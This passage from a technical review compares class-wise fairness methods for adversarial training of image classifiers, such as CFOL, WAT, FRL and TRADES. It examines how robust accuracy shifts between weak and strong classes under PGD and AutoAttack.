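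Even the gain in average accuracy needs to be tested with a different attack. The 32.7% error under PGD is only six points above the same network's error on clean images, a very small gap for a ResNet-50 at this perturbation size. Amerehi and Healy attacked the networks only with PGD, so the new labels may have made PGD less effective without making the network much more robust.

### Whether weak classes rise or strong ones fall

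The published averages give a lower limit on what the stronger classes lost. On CIFAR-10, the two weakest classes under standard training averaged 24.0% and the two weakest under CFOL averaged 33.0%, so the original pair gained an average of at least nine points. Because the average over all ten classes fell by 1.2 points, the other eight lost an average of at least 3.8 points. By the same reasoning, WAT's results under AutoAttack imply that the classes other than TRADES's weakest also lost an average of at least 3.8 points.

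In these tests, weak classes therefore did improve, but stronger classes got worse. Sun and colleagues make this criticism of FRL, and state that it increased the average error both with and without an attack. Their own results only partly support the claim about average error. Compared with PGD training, the stronger version of FRL raised the average error on clean images by 1.7 points but lowered it under attack by 1.6. TRADES did better under attack, with an average error 3.9 points lower than FRL's.

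The shift is much larger in the long-tailed experiment by Zhao and colleagues. Average robust accuracy on the two most common classes fell from 84.0% with TRADES to 66.4% with the full method, and the pair penalty alone accounts for 12 percentage points of this drop. These averages are calculated from the accuracies for all ten classes and for the eight rarest, which is possible because the test set has the same number of images in each class.

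Average robust accuracy on the balanced test set still rose, from 30.1% to 34.9%, because eight classes gained and two lost. But those two are the common classes, which make up about 59% of the training images. If classes appeared in the same proportions in deployment, the method would probably lower overall accuracy. The method makes more sense when an attacker can choose which class to attack, or when errors on rare classes do more harm.

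Some methods appear to make weak classes more robust without making strong ones less so. Balance adversarial training improved accuracy under PGD on birds, cats and deer, while accuracy on the other classes stayed about the same or improved. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides CIFAR-10 into five easy classes and five hard ones, and reports that regularising hard training examples raised robust accuracy in both groups. But a general improvement in robustness does not necessarily narrow the gap between classes.

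### Attacks that the training did not use

A defence trained on PGD may learn to resist PGD in particular. The next table shows how much of each method's lead over its baseline remained under AutoAttack. The rows report different kinds of accuracy and sometimes use different networks, so only the two figures within a row can be compared.

| Method and baseline | Accuracy measured | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
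|---|---|---|---|
| CFOL over standard adversarial training | Worst class | 8.5 points | 8.1 points |
| WAT over TRADES | Worst class | 11.4 points | 8.4 points |
| Confusion-geometry rebalancing over TRADES | Eight rarest classes | 6.1 points | 5.4 points |
| Hard-class-pair reweighting over TRADES | Average | 6.5 points | 0.8 points |

The gains from CFOL, WAT and confusion-geometry rebalancing mostly persisted. CFOL's worst class still reached only 20.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 12.6% for standard training, and the average fell from 46.4% to 44.4%. The CFOL network's clean accuracy also differed in that test, so it seems to come from a different training run, and the small change in its lead means little.

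Hard-class-pair reweighting lost nearly all of its advantage. Its remaining lead of 0.8 points is smaller than a 1.2-point anomaly in the same results. The network with standard adversarial training scored higher under AutoAttack (46.9%) than under 100-step PGD (45.7%), although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. In the same comparison, GAIRAT, which gives more weight to individual training images near a decision boundary, beat TRADES by three points under 20-step PGD but trailed it by 11 under AutoAttack.

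These methods all work during training, so they can't measure how uneven a finished classifier is. Shah and colleagues designed their class scores to do that.
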